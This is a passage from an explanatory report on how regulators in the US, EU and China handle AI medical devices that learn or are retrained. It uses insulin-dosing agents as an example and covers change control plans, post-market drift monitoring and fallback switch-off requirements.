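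A company that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under a plan and tested the new version against the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Fibresolve doesn't learn between such updates.

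### European rules and their dates

In the European Union, a learning medical device comes under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Most AI devices need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks them before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can require a new assessment. The AI Act has a similar rule for a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the company defined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires companies to reduce the risk that such a system's biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

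A planned update that is exempt under the AI Act could still need a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the two laws define an important change differently, and that the AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description of the update must be.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The EU postponed them in July 2026 by adopting Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's duties. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives these dates.

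The Commission also proposed in December 2025 to add predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation, but legislators were still negotiating in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but object that the plans cover only changes a company can anticipate. That is a limitation, but for insulin it is also a safeguard, because nobody can test an unforeseen change.

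China's regulator is stricter and doesn't allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Retraining on new data counts as a major change, which needs a new submission, if performance changes by a statistically significant amount. Whether a change is significant depends partly on the size of the test. With 100 separate cases for each version, a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 82 per cent wouldn't be significant, but with 10,000 a fall from 90 to 89 per cent would.

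### Has anyone authorised a device that keeps learning?

No regulator appears to have authorised a treatment or monitoring device that keeps learning its policy without preset limits. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe AI devices on the market as generally locked, meaning they don't change in use. Public documents can't fully settle the question, because about a sixth of the US change plans in the study that Eglovitch reports had no published modification protocol to show how the device updates.

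Some authorised insulin pumps adapt to the wearer. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the wearer's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that person's glucose readings. The adjustment rule is fixed, and the FDA reviewed it as part of the device. The rule is a form of adaptive control, so engineers can test it like any other controller. An agent that explores different doses, or that changes one person's doses because of what happened to another, would be much harder to test in advance.

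Oralytics and the other learning agents described earlier ran in research studies. Permission for a study covers a limited number of people for a limited time, so it isn't a precedent for selling a learning device.

### What a regulator can check

For a fixed policy, a regulator can check the inputs, the outputs, the limits and the measured performance. Suppose an insulin pump's policy depends on glucose at 73 levels, its rate of change at 21 levels and the insulin still active in the body at 41 levels. That makes about 63,000 states, and a computer can quickly confirm that the dose is within the limit in each.

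Checking the effects of a sequence of doses is far harder than checking each dose, because there are too many possible sequences to examine. A regulator can therefore verify every dose separately and still not know every reward path the policy could follow over a day.

An online agent is harder still to assess because it has no final policy to examine. The regulator can instead check the rule that produces updates, the bounds on them and the tests that can block them. It can also ask for the reward formula, the scores it gives to deliberately harmful policies, and a clinician's review of the trajectories with the highest reward. These checks can reveal harmful behavior but can't rule it out, so approval should depend mainly on hard limits and on trials in patients.

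### After release

The company has to keep checking that the conditions in its safety case still hold. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that compares the distribution of each input in new patients with that in earlier ones. They tested it on a sepsis prediction model using data from two hospitals. At its working threshold, it gave no false alarms on patients from the original hospital, but it needed batches of 500 patients to detect the second hospital every time. A home service that enrols 40 people a month would take more than a year to collect a batch that large.

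AEGIS detects only changes in the inputs. If insulin starts to affect wearers more strongly but their readings look the same, AEGIS will miss the change. For the glucose system, the company should also compare the glucose level after each dose with the level a patient model predicted.

AEGIS decides whether to release a new version separately from whether the current version is still performing acceptably. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the data in one test, the retrained model detected only 43 per cent of sepsis cases, and the model already in use also failed on that data. A company in that position has no good version to use, which is why an insulin pump needs the clinician-approved fallback described earlier.

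Incident reports won't reveal a slow decline in glucose control. If 5,000 wearers' time in range falls from 75 to 70 per cent, each spends 72 fewer minutes a day in the healthy range, but there may be no single event to report. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found that the US reporting system was insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness. The company should therefore report individual injuries and also publish overall results on a fixed schedule, with separate figures for high-risk groups.

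US rules on this are still developing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes Congress's request that the FDA assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after release. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on ways to monitor generative AI devices according to their risk.

Someone must have the authority to switch the agent off at any hour without waiting for management approval. If the agent controls insulin, switching it off must start the fallback, not stop delivery. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. After restoring an earlier policy for an online agent, the team must also remove the faulty data or correct the update rule. Otherwise, the agent may learn the same mistake again.

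Changes such as a new sensor, a different insulin, a new group of patients or an edited reward should reopen the safety case even when no learning is involved. For example, if the company replaces a sensor that reads every five minutes with one that reads every minute, and the agent decides at each reading, keeping the discount factor at 0.99 per step shortens the agent's planning horizon from about eight hours to less than two. The company should compare every change with the conditions in the safety case before asking whether the law requires a new submission.
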